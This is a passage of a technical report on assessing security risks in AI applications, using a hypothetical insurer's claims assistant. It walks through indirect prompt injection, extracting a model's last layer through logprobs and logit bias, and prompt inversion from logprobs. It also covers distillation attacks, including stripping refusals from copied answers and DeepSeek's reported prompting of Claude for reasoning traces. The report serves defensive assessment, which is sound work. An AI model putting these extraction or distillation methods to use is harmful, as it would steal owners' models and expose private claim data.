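# Security risks of integrated AI systems: how models, data and documents leak, and how to inspect for it

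## What an AI application is made of, and how to map what could be taken from it

An AI application is software that uses a trained model to process documents, records and requests. The model takes in text and produces text, while the rest of the application selects the model's input, acts on its output and controls who can use it. Engineers connect the model to search indexes, databases, email and third-party code because the model alone has no information about things like a recent insurance claim or a particular customer's policy. At each connection, information moves to a place where different people can read it.

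The US standards institute NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a NIST presentation on the same subject, Vassilev lists four goals an attacker may have: interrupting the model's service, corrupting its output, getting round the owner's restrictions on its use, and learning something about the training data or the model's parameters. Vassilev calls the last of these privacy compromise. An attacker could also take the documents, instructions and passwords that a working application holds, which that definition doesn't cover. According to RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, two systems with similar capabilities can attract different attacks, depending on how their owners built and connected them. An assessment therefore starts with a map of the particular system.

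### One question, from user to answer

A hypothetical insurer has a claims assistant with 2,000 users. Most are the insurer's own claims handlers, and the rest are policyholders who use it through the website. A handler asks whether a particular policy covers a burst pipe in a house that had been empty for six weeks.

The web application checks the handler's login and runs the question through a filter. Such filters classify prompts, remove personal data and look for known attack patterns, according to *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS. The question then reaches the gateway, a software library that routes an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the access keys for them. The insurer's developers took this library from a public code repository, and every request passes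 through it unencrypted. The insurer runs the assistant's main model itself, on rented cloud servers, and buys two smaller services from outside providers, for translation and for reading scanned forms.

Before the model answers, the application looks for relevant text. The insurer has cut its claims manuals, settlement guidance and internal memos into 20,000 passages and put them in a retrieval index, the searchable store of document passages from which an application feeds its model. A small embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The application converts the question too, and compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p* by cosine similarity:

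cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The similarity score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The application keeps the five highest-scoring passages. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The score doesn't reflect whether the reader is allowed to see a passage, so unless a developer has added a check on access rights, a policyholder who asks about empty houses gets an answer drawn from the same five passages as the handler's.

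Application code now joins the passages and the question to a system prompt. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a system prompt as a predefined input or set of instructions that guides the model's behaviour. The insurer uses its system prompt to set the tone of the answers, name the tools and instruct the model to refer any claim above a certain sum to a senior handler. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats this assembly step as a security boundary in its own right. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in a document as if the user had given it, which is known as indirect prompt injection.

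The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities,

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, determine the scores. This model has 70 billion of them, and at two bytes each they fill 140 gigabytes. Whoever holds the weights can run the model.

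The passages give the general rule on empty houses, but not the terms of this policy. So the model writes a short structured request with the policy number and the name of a tool, which is an outside function it can call. Application code runs the query on the policy database and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The assistant has one other tool, which sends email. Both tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that tool results typically re-enter the model's context with no explicit label for how far to trust them.

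An output filter checks the finished text, and the handler reads that cover for escaping water lapsed after 30 days. By then the application has also logged the question, the passages, the policy record and the answer, and may have cached them to speed up repeated questions. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a cache without proper separation can expose one organisation's entries to another. An assessor who traces only the path from question to answer will miss these copies.

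Some applications have more parts than the claims assistant. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) describes agentic systems, which take actions towards a goal, as a language model with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Chu adds an interface through which agents pass work to one another. The claims assistant keeps no memory between conversations and works alone, so its map has fewer parts.

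### From base model to release

Another company trained the base model and published the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. As published, it could discuss insurance in general terms. The insurer wanted the model to decide claims the way its own handlers do, and needed examples to teach it.

The insurer sent 60,000 past claim decisions from its archive to a labelling contractor. The contractor's staff read each file and used a guide written by the insurer to mark what the handler had decided and which rule applied. An outside firm therefore held both the records and the guide during the job.

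The insurer's engineers then fine-tuned the model, which means that they trained an existing model further on their own data. Changing all 70 billion weights would have been expensive, so they trained an adapter, a small file of weight changes. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the usual method leaves *W* alone and learns two thin matrices, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*), whose product is added to it:

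*W′* = *W* + *BA*

The adapter stores *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers, while the full matrix stores *dk*. With *d* = *k* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, the adapter stores 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the full matrix's 67 million. An adapter for a model of this size is typically a few hundred megabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

During training, the engineers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the adapter at intermediate stages. They tested the result on decisions held back from training and copied the final version to the servers that answer questions. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that different teams typically handle the stages of a model's life and keep the model in separate storage between stages, so old checkpoints can sit in places the operating team has never looked at. ETSI requires organisations to keep non-public training data in the training and development environments only.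 If the insurer complies, the answering servers hold no claim files, but they do hold the adapter, which consists of adjustments computed from those files.

The insurer has two sets of duties under ETSI's definitions. It is a System Operator because it runs the assistant, and a Developer because it adapted a model, even though it did not train one from scratch.

### What is worth stealing, and to whom

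Microsoft advises starting a threat model with assets and considering attacks later. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful starting list, dividing the secrets of a system with several AI components into training data, the model itself (including its architecture, training settings and any confidential adapter), the knowledge database and users' queries. The paper discusses the knowledge database mainly as something to keep correct and available, but for an insurer its confidentiality matters at least as much.

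*Weights.* A thief with a full set of weights can run the model without paying or being monitored by its owner, and can train away its safety restrictions. Rival developers and governments have the most use for a leading model's weights. The loss is permanent because the owner cannot recall the copied file or change it like a password.

A competing insurer might want the adapter, but a fraud ring would get more from it. With the adapter and the public base model, the ring could test thousands of invented claims on its own copy of the assistant and send the insurer only the ones that passed. Retraining the adapter costs very little. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so if a claim decision averages 1,000 tokens, one pass over 60,000 decisions needs about 6 × 70 billion × 60 million ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single data-centre processor running at 4 × 10¹⁴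 operations a second would finish in about 18 hours. But at one hour each, the decisions represent about 33 years of one handler's working time. Because the adapter is built from that work, an assessor who values it at the price of the computing will rank it far too low.

*Behaviour.* Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, or a working copy of its behaviour, by querying it. To copy the behaviour, an attacker collects the target model's answers and trains a surrogate model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, a standard technique with many legitimate uses. The surrogate's value depends on the buyer. A start-up that wants a competent claims assistant cares how well the copy performs, while a fraud ring cares about fidelity, meaning how closely the copy's answers match the target's, mistakes included. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*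 (Wang and Luan, 2026) also cites work in which extracting a model enabled attackers to recover training data.

*Training records and users' questions.* The claim files name people and describe their injuries, debts and burgled houses. Identity thieves and blackmailers would pay for them, and a claimant's opponent in court might too. Wang and Luan distinguish training data extraction, which reconstructs a record's content, from membership inference, which shows only that a given record was in the training set. Membership alone can be harmful when it reveals that someone made a claim. If the records leaked, the insurer would face regulators and have to pay compensation, and the harm to policyholders could not be reversed. Handlers' daily questions contain the same kind of information, and it is more recent.

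*Documents.* Claimants' lawyers could use the settlement guidance, which lists the most that handlers may offer, to negotiate higher settlements. If the insurer settles 40,000 claims a year and the leak raises the average settlement by £50, the leak would cost £2 million a year until the insurer rewrites the guidance. Fraudsters could use the passages on fraud indicators to avoid detection.

*Instructions.* The system prompt is worth little in itself and takes an afternoon to rewrite. Attackers want it as a guide to the rest of the application, since it lists the tools and the amount above which a person reviews a claim. A leak becomes serious when a developer has pasted a password into the prompt.

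*Access keys.* A thief can use the keys in the gateway to run up the insurer's bills, the key for the policy database to read its records, and the key for the email account to read and send email. Anyone who steals the keys can also sell them. The insurer can revoke a key in minutes, so the damage depends mostly on how long the theft goes unnoticed.

*Training methods.* A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) has training methods that competitors would want, including its mix of data sources, filtering rules and training settings. The insurer's equivalent is its labelling guide, which sets out in plain English the rules that the adapter learned from examples. The contractor has a copy in its files.

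### What changes when the base model is public

The insurer has no reason to keep the 70 billion base weights secret, because anyone can download them. Its confidential assets are the adapter, the data and the documents. It still has to verify that its copy of the base weights is genuine, and ETSI obliges developers to publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a file) so that others can check. A frontier developer that sells access to its model does need to keep the full weights secret, because they contain nearly everything that its spending on training bought, in one file or a small set of files.

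Engineers often merge the adapter into the base model to make it answer faster, storing *W′* in place of *W* and *BA*. Anyone who has the merged file can download *W* and subtract it from *W′* to recover *BA*, the insurer's adapter, apart from rounding errors. Assessors can miss this because the file looks like a 140-gigabyte copy of a public model. The insurer should protect a merged file as strictly as the adapter itself.

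The public base model also helps the attacker. Chu classifies an attacker's knowledge as black-box (only inputs and outputs), grey-box (the architecture as well) or white-box (everything, including the weights). An outsider who learns which base model the insurer used has white-box knowledge of all but a few hundred megabytes of the model, and can build a surrogate from the same base.

An organisation that rents a closed model does not hold the model's weights and cannot protect them. Its map covers its documents, instructions, keys and any records it uploaded for fine-tuning, and includes the model provider as another company that holds this material.

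### Who can reach it

Researchers classify attackers by their level of access. Vassilev lists control over the training set, the model or the source code, and the ability to send queries. Banerjee and colleagues rank access from remote use, through administrator-level control of the software and the ability to observe the hardware's behaviour, to physical possession of the machine. These categories suit laboratory research, but an assessor has to match them to people, and four kinds of people are enough for the claims assistant.

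A **public user** can ask questions and read answers. Policyholders have this access. A stranger who sends the insurer a repair estimate has part of this access without ever logging in, because the stranger's text enters the prompt when the assistant later reads the estimate.

An **employee** can also ask questions, usually with rights to more documents. A few administrators can also read logs, edit the system prompt and copy files, which puts them much higher on the ladder than the other two thousand users.

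A **supplier** has whatever access the contract or the software allows. The labelling contractor held training data, the gateway's maintainers write code that runs inside the application, and the cloud company owns the machines.

An **intruder** has taken over someone else's account or computer and has that person's rights. A stolen password can give an intruder anything from a handler's access to an administrator's, which covers nearly everything.

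These levels describe where an attacker starts. Banerjee and colleagues argue that attackers can chain weaknesses in different layers. For example, a crafted prompt could trigger a fault in a software library, letting a remote user cause effects that would normally require more access.

### Drawing the map

The mapping has four steps: listing the components, drawing the data flows, marking where access rights change, and recording who can reach each asset.

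For the inventory, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on a voluntary minimum list of what a "software bill of materials" for AI should contain. The list includes each model's producer, version, hash, licence and lineage (the earlier model it descends from). For each dataset, it includes where the data came from, who labelled it and how sensitive it is. The insurer's entry for the adapter would list the base model, the 60,000 decisions, the contractor and the date. If the person compiling the inventory cannot find a version number or a model's hash, the group wants them to write "unknown", and an assessor should treat each "unknown" as a finding. The Coalition for Secure AI would add the filters, the embedding model, the caches and every tool. The G7 group considered including a field for how much a system may decide on its own, but left it out. An assessor should add it,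 because an email tool that waits for a handler's approval is a much smaller risk than one that sends immediately.

The group also concedes that an inventory is not enough by itself. The inventory lists access controls in general terms but has no field for which people can actually read a given item. The remaining steps supply that information.

The next step is to draw a data flow diagram, with boxes for components and arrows for what moves between them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the transfer protocol, and spending at least two hours with the people who built the system, the first hour just to agree on what the system is. Design documents are a poor guide, and Microsoft's newer advice is to map the system as it actually operates. For the claims assistant, that means taking one real question and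 finding every place its text appeared, including the log and the scanning service. RAND says most real-world failures start in the "glue code" between components, and Microsoft reports much the same from its experience with development teams. Neither gives a count, so the claim is a practitioner's judgement, but it is a good enough reason to examine the arrows as closely as the boxes.

The assessor then marks each trust boundary, a line where data passes to someone with different rights. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, uses "trust levels" for the access rights that an application grants to outside parties. In the claims assistant, the boundary between the insurer and the contractor is obvious, but others are inside the software. The policy-database tool logs in with its own account, which can read every policy. When a policyholder asks a question, the tool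 acts for someone with far fewer rights than it has, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The same boundary runs through the retrieval index, where a memo that a manager wrote for handlers can end up in a policyholder's answer. ETSI's rule is that an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. For this tool, that would mean reading one policy at a time, with the rights of the person asking.

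Last, the assessor records who can reach each asset and how. Microsoft considers a threat well written if it covers who acts, what they need beforehand, what they do, and how the asset and its users are affected. It helps to test the entries. For example, if policyholders are listed as unable to read settlement guidance, someone should log in as a policyholder and ask for it.

For the claims assistant, the result looks like this:

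| Asset | Location | Path out | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Public repository; model servers | Open download | Anyone; nothing secret to lose |
| Adapter, or merged model | Model servers, training storage, old checkpoints, backups | File copy | Employee with administrator rights, supplier (cloud company), intruder |
| Behaviour | Every answer | Many questions, whose answers train a surrogate | Public user, employee |
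| 60,000 claim records | Claims archive, training storage, contractor's systems; traces in the adapter | File copy; an answer that repeats a record | Supplier (contractor), employee, intruder; public user through answers |
| 20,000 document passages | Retrieval index, logs, cache | Answers that quote or paraphrase; copy of the index | Public user, employee, intruder |
| System prompt | Application code, every assembled prompt, logs | An answer that repeats it; copy of the code | Public user, employee, supplier (gateway) |
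| Policy records and users' questions | Policy database, prompts, logs, scanning and translation services | Tool results, outgoing email, copied logs | Public user, employee, supplier, intruder |
| Access keys | Gateway settings and memory | Hostile code in the library; copied settings file | Supplier (gateway), employee with administrator rights, intruder |
| Labelling guide and training settings | Contractor's files, code repository | File copy; staff who change employers | Supplier (contractor), employee, intruder |

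The rows need an order of priority. The usual method multiplies harm by likelihood. Microsoft proposes ranking by harm first, because the usual method understates rare disasters in very large systems, where a one-in-a-million behaviour can occur thousands of times a day. Ranking by harm first also makes sense for the smaller claims assistant. If each of its 2,000 users asks 20 questions a day, a one-in-a-million leak happens about once in 25 days, or more than a dozen times a year. That is tolerable for a line of the system prompt but too often for a medical file.

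The "path out" column also helps an assessor with a fixed budget make the main decision in any assessment of this kind, which is how much whole-system inspection the system needs. Runtime output monitoring checks the prompts, answers and tool calls of a running system, and can catch only what leaves by those routes. Whole-system inspection also examines components, data flows, permissions, suppliers and infrastructure, so it covers the copied files and stolen keys too, but it costs far more.

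## Checking whether the query interface reveals the model's weights

Some query interfaces return numbers along with the text, such as the probability of each token, and accept settings that change how the software picks the next token. Developers use these features to measure a model's confidence or to restrict it to a fixed list of answers. With enough queries, an outsider can use the same features to calculate some of the weights without access to the weight file.

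### Solving for a simple model

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues did this to the prediction services that companies such as Amazon and BigML were selling. Those services returned a confidence score with each answer, to as many as 16 significant digits. One of the simplest models on offer was logistic regression, which an insurer might use to score claims for fraud:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *β*)))

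Here *x* is a list of *d* inputs, *w* holds one weight per input, *β* is a constant and *p* is the returned score. Anyone who has *p* can undo the formula:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w* · *x* + *β*

The attacker knows the left side and chose *x*, so each query gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns. Solving for all of them takes *d* + 1 queries, provided no equation follows from the others. An easy choice is one query with every input at zero, then one query per input with that input at 1 and the rest at zero. Suppose a model with two inputs returns 0.269, 0.450 and 0.182 for these queries. The left sides are then −1.0, −0.2 and −1.5, so *β* is −1.0 and the weights are 0.8 and −0.5.

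Tramèr's group needed 41 queries on average to copy its two-class logistic models, and never more than 113. On Google's service the attack would have cost less than ten cents. The price depends on how many inputs the model takes, not on how much data the owner used to train it. A small neural network was harder to copy because its equations are not linear, but 11,125 queries produced a copy of a 2,225-weight network that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

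This approach doesn't scale to a language model, which has billions of weights in many non-linear layers, but the model's last step is linear.

### The last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked that step. Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it has condensed the prompt into a hidden state *g*, a list of *h* numbers. Engineers call *h* the model's width. The last layer is a matrix *W* with one row per token and *h* columns, and the logits are

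*z* = *W* *g*

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while the width, *h*, is usually a few thousand. Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns, so the logit vectors span at most *h* dimensions, however many prompts the attacker sends.

A toy model with four tokens and width two shows the effect. Let the rows of *W* be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts give three hidden states:

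| Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| (2, 5) | (2, 5, 7, −3) |

The third logit vector is 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second, so it adds no new direction, and neither would a fourth. An attacker who sees only the right-hand column can conclude that the width is two.

For a real model, the attacker sends more than *h* prompts and makes the logit vectors the columns of a matrix *Q* = *WH*, where *H* holds the unseen hidden states. The rank of *Q*, its number of independent directions, equals the width if *W* and *H* both have rank *h*. Because computers round their arithmetic, the attacker measures the rank with a singular value decomposition, *Q* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, which lists the independent directions by size. The sizes drop sharply after the *h*-th. Carlini and colleagues found the width to within one of the true value for five of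 the six open models they tested. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal precision.

The decomposition also yields the layer itself. If the attacker keeps only the *h* largest directions,

*U*Σ = *QV* = *W*(*HV*) = *WG*

where *G* is an unknown invertible matrix with *h* rows and columns. In the toy model the attacker can skip the decomposition and simply set the first two logit vectors side by side. The result has rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2), which is *W* multiplied by the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). More queries would not reveal which version the owner holds, because a model with last layer *WG* and hidden states *G*⁻¹*g* gives identical logits. Carlini and colleagues proved that for standard transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, no set of queries can pin down *W* exactly.

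### Getting at hidden logits

None of the commercial interfaces that the group knew of returned full logit vectors. OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of the probabilities (logprobs) of the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a logit bias, a number that the software adds to the logit of a token the user chooses, before it picks the next token. OpenAI documents a range from −100, which usually blocks the token, to 100, which almost guarantees that it is picked.

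The attack combined the two features. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the usual favourite, token *R*. If *y* stands for the returned logprobs, then for each lifted token *i*

*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

Each query therefore gives four logits relative to *R*, and the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time. With OpenAI's permission, the group ran this on five of its models:

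| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The paper's abstract gives a cost of under $2,000 for extracting GPT-3.5-turbo's matrix, but that figure fits only the cheaper of the two versions.

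### How much of the model this is

The claims assistant's base model has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its last layer holds about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the model's 70 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below, and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The width is probably more useful than the layer itself, since it is a good guide to a model's total size, which some developers keep secret.

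An assessor can also work out how much traffic the attack would need. At four logits per query and one generated token per answer, extracting the full layer takes about 263 million queries. The assistant's 2,000 users send a total of 40,000 questions a day, so that is 18 years of their traffic. Finding only the width takes about 17 million queries, or 14 months of traffic. Longer answers can carry several logit vectors each, which reduces the number of queries. It also reduces the number of tokens the attacker pays for, because one prompt then yields several vectors.

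This attack poses even less risk to the insurer, because its base model is public. Adapters usually change matrices deeper in the model and leave the last layer unchanged. If the insurer's engineers confirm that this is true of their adapter, a successful attack would recover only weights that anyone can download.

### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the group warned them. OpenAI stopped the bias from changing the returned logprobs, though it still affects which token the software picks. Customers noticed in early March 2024. One had been using the bias to limit the top list to a chosen set of tokens, and asked for a workaround in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, noted that the list could now hold 20 tokens instead of five.

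After the change, the attack needed more queries but was still possible. An attacker can raise the bias on one token until the model chooses it over the token it would otherwise have picked. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two logits, and the attacker can find it by seeing only which token the model chooses. The best version that Carlini and colleagues built, which searches on many tokens at once, used 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query with logprobs. For the claims assistant's model, the attack would take about 266 years of traffic instead of 18.

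Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, extracted slightly more information from the chosen token. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic no query can reveal that constant. But computers round numbers to a grid whose spacing doubles at every power of two. For example, a model with logits of 30 and 28 gives the same probabilities as one with logits of 29.875 and 27.875. If an attacker adds 2 to the larger logit and about 4.0000014 to the smaller, both sums in the first model round to 32, and the software's tie-breaking rule can choose the token that originally had the larger logit. In the second model, the sums fall just below 32, where the grid is finer, and the other token is chosen. Chen and Gong needed at most 52 queries to recover a pair of logits exactly, assuming that the logits stay fixed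 between queries and that the attacker knows their approximate range. The method worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three common serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. They also extracted the whole last layer of a small model with width 64, again up to an invertible matrix.

Their remedy is to subtract the largest logit from all of them before adding any bias. In their tests, this hid the constant without changing which tokens the software picked, but the bias search still finds the gaps between logits.

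Carlini and colleagues had suggested replacing the bias with a list of banned tokens. But a user can still rank the tokens by probability by repeatedly asking for the next token and banning it. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) showed that such rankings, even without probabilities, reveal the model's width and an approximate last layer. On Pythia-70M, a small open model, the approximation was closer to the true layer than a sibling model's layer was only when the rankings covered roughly 16,000 tokens. Getting a ranking that long through bans takes about 16,000 queries per prompt, and the attack needs many thousands of prompts, so a ban list leaks much more slowly than a bias does. The paper recommends that providers who publish rankings include no more tokens than the model's width. That limit protects the layer only if users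 cannot also set a bias, which would let them move any token into the published ranking.

### What else the probabilities give away

Token probabilities can identify the model that produced them. Nearly all current models scale each hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts the hidden states on a sphere. The last layer then stretches the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions that is unique to the model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared outputs from four open models and found that each model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than the other models' outputs did. Reconstructing an ellipse from queries is impractical for a large model because the number of queries grows faster than the cube of the model's width, and the computing time grows as the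 sixth power of the width. For a width of 8,192, the computation would take around 3 × 10²³ steps.

A model's owner can use this signature to test whether a suspicious service is running the model's weights. An outsider could also use it to identify the public base model behind the insurer's claims assistant. The ellipse depends only on the final scaling and the last layer, so if the adapter changes neither, the assistant's outputs still lie on the base model's ellipse. The outsider could test them against each public model in turn, and a match would give white-box knowledge of nearly the whole system. The test needs probabilities for thousands of tokens, so an interface that returns only 20 and doesn't allow logit bias reveals too few.

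Even 20 values can reveal something about the prompt. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers on the logits of the one-word answers. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly revealed things that affect the answer, such as blur. With more logits, the classifiers could also tell the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and to some degree which other objects were in the picture. One test used only the top 20 logits, the number that many leading providers return.

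Logprobs can also reveal hidden text prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs these prompts from the logprobs of several successive tokens. The claims assistant's prompts contain policy records and internal guidance. Its output filter checks only the finished text, so if the interface attached logprobs to each answer, they would bypass the filter.

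Some more theoretical papers study whether logits could reveal the behaviour of the whole model. The logits can be arranged in a huge table with a row for every prompt and a column for every combination of continuation and next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reported that these tables have approximately low rank in real models, meaning that weighted sums of a few rows nearly reproduce the rest. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, had already given an efficient way to learn models whose output distribution is exactly low-rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, then proved that logit queries are enough to learn an approximately low-rank model efficiently.

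The proof requires the approximation error to fall much faster with rank than it does in practice. It assumes an error of 1/*d*^C at rank *d*, for some large constant C, but the error measured in a real one-billion-parameter model was roughly 1/*d*^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times higher. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on an eight-million-parameter story model, produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". An assessor can treat the result as a reason to limit access to full logits, but it is not a working method for copying a large model.

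### Inspecting the interface

The assessor should first check what the interface returns, because the screen may not show all of it. The insurer's website displays only text, but the web application behind it may pass any setting that a browser sends through the gateway to the model server, and return the full response. To test this, the assessor logs in as each kind of user, adds settings for logprobs, logit bias and banned tokens to an ordinary question, and reads the raw response.

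If the interface accepts a bias, the assessor can gauge how serious the problem is by sending the same prompt twice, with and without a moderate bias on one of the listed tokens. If that token's logprob changes by more than the small variation between identical requests, the attack that needs fewer queries is possible. If the bias affects only which token is chosen, the slower search is still possible. The assessor can estimate the total number of queries without running either attack in full, by multiplying the model's width by the vocabulary size and the queries per logit, and then compare that total with the interface's rate limits. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, which makes per-account limits less effective.

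For every field that comes back, the assessor then asks who uses it and what they would lose without it.

| Field or setting | What it can reveal | Who needs it | Restriction and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs for the whole vocabulary | Width, last layer, identity of the base model | Engineers testing the model | Limit to the test environment; ordinary users lose nothing |
| Top 5 or 20 logprobs | Traces of the prompt | Developers who measure confidence | Return a band such as "low" or "high"; close answers become hard to compare |
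| Logit bias that changes the logprobs | Every relative logit, cheaply | Developers who score a fixed set of answers | Compute logprobs before adding the bias; unlikely answers drop off the list |
| Logit bias alone | Every relative logit, at about 15 times as many queries | Developers who steer style or force a format | Set it on the server; users cannot adjust it |
| Banned tokens | The order of tokens, slowly | Developers who block particular words | Fix the list on the server; users cannot add to it |
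| Confidence score from a simple classifier | All of its weights | Staff who decide which claims to review | Round it or return a band; ranking within a band disappears |

Rounding scores protects a model less than removing them. Tramèr's group found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on its attacks on logistic models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used only the predicted label. Rounding logprobs also cannot stop a bias search, which does not use them. Storing the model at lower precision does not help either. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same width from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. Adding random noise to the logits makes the recovered layer less accurate, but it also makes the answers less useful.

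The claims assistant can use strict settings because policyholders need only text. If handlers want to know when an answer is uncertain, the application can work that out internally and show a single flag. The insurer's engineers can keep full logprobs on a test server that outsiders cannot reach. Someone could still collect the answers and train a surrogate on their text, because the answers have to stay readable.

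## Estimating how easily the model's behaviour can be copied

An attacker can make a working copy of a model from its ordinary answers, without probabilities or special settings. The method is called distillation, and large developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when someone uses it on a model whose owner has forbidden it. To judge the risk, an assessor has to estimate how many answers a useful copy needs and how closely it would match the original.

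### From questions to a copy

The attacker starts by choosing questions that cover the behaviour worth copying, because the surrogate keeps its earlier behaviour on anything the questions leave out. Someone copying the claims assistant could write a template for a claim, with blanks for the cause of damage, the amount and the state of the house, and have another model fill it in thousands of ways.

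The attacker then sends the questions, stores the answers and discards the bad ones. The attacker usually discards refusals too, so the surrogate doesn't learn the target's restrictions.

Next, the attacker fine-tunes the surrogate on the stored answers, which makes it more likely to produce them. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

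where P is the surrogate's probability for each token, given the question and the answer so far. *L* would be zero if the surrogate were certain of every token that the target wrote. The attacker needs only the target's text to compute it.

Finally, the attacker tests the surrogate on questions held back from training, and measures how often it agrees with the target (its fidelity) separately from how often it is right (its task accuracy). Suppose the target and the surrogate each decide 900 of 1,000 test claims correctly, and the only possible decisions are to pay or refuse. If they make the same 100 mistakes, they agree on every claim. If they have no mistakes in common, they agree on only 800. Both surrogates would be equally accurate, but a fraud ring could use only the first to find bad claims that the insurer will pay.

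Raw agreement can mislead when one answer dominates. If the target pays 80% of claims, a program that always answers "pay" agrees with it 80% of the time. An assessor should therefore compare the surrogate's fidelity with that of a trivial rule and that of the public base model before any training, and count only the improvement over the base model as copying.

### Why reasoning and tool records are worth more

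A surrogate model can learn very little from a decision alone. If the assistant refuses a burst-pipe claim, the refusal doesn't show whether the reason was the empty house, the late report or the small amount. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reasoning trace for this claim would mention that cover for escaping water lapses once a house has been empty for 30 days, and that this house had been empty for six weeks. The surrogate could then apply the same rule to other claims. The trace also provides several hundred tokens to learn from instead of one.

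Someone copying the model can learn its procedure from records of tool use. Unlike the finished answer, these records show that the assistant looked up the policy before answering, which fields it requested, and what it did when the policy number didn't exist.

In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls reasoning transcripts the most valuable data for copying. Developers often hide these transcripts or show only a summary, so copiers look for substitutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such an explanation may not match the process that led to the answer, but it can still be good training material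 if it gets from the question to the right result.

Policyholders see only finished answers from the claims assistant. When the assessor inspects the raw response for stray probabilities, they will also see whether it contains reasoning or tool calls.

### Experiments on commercial models

Researchers were copying commercial language models by 2023. In *Model Leeching*, Birch and colleagues wrote a prompt template for one task, used it to collect answers from ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a far smaller model, to reproduce them. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work and reports a more demanding experiment on current models.

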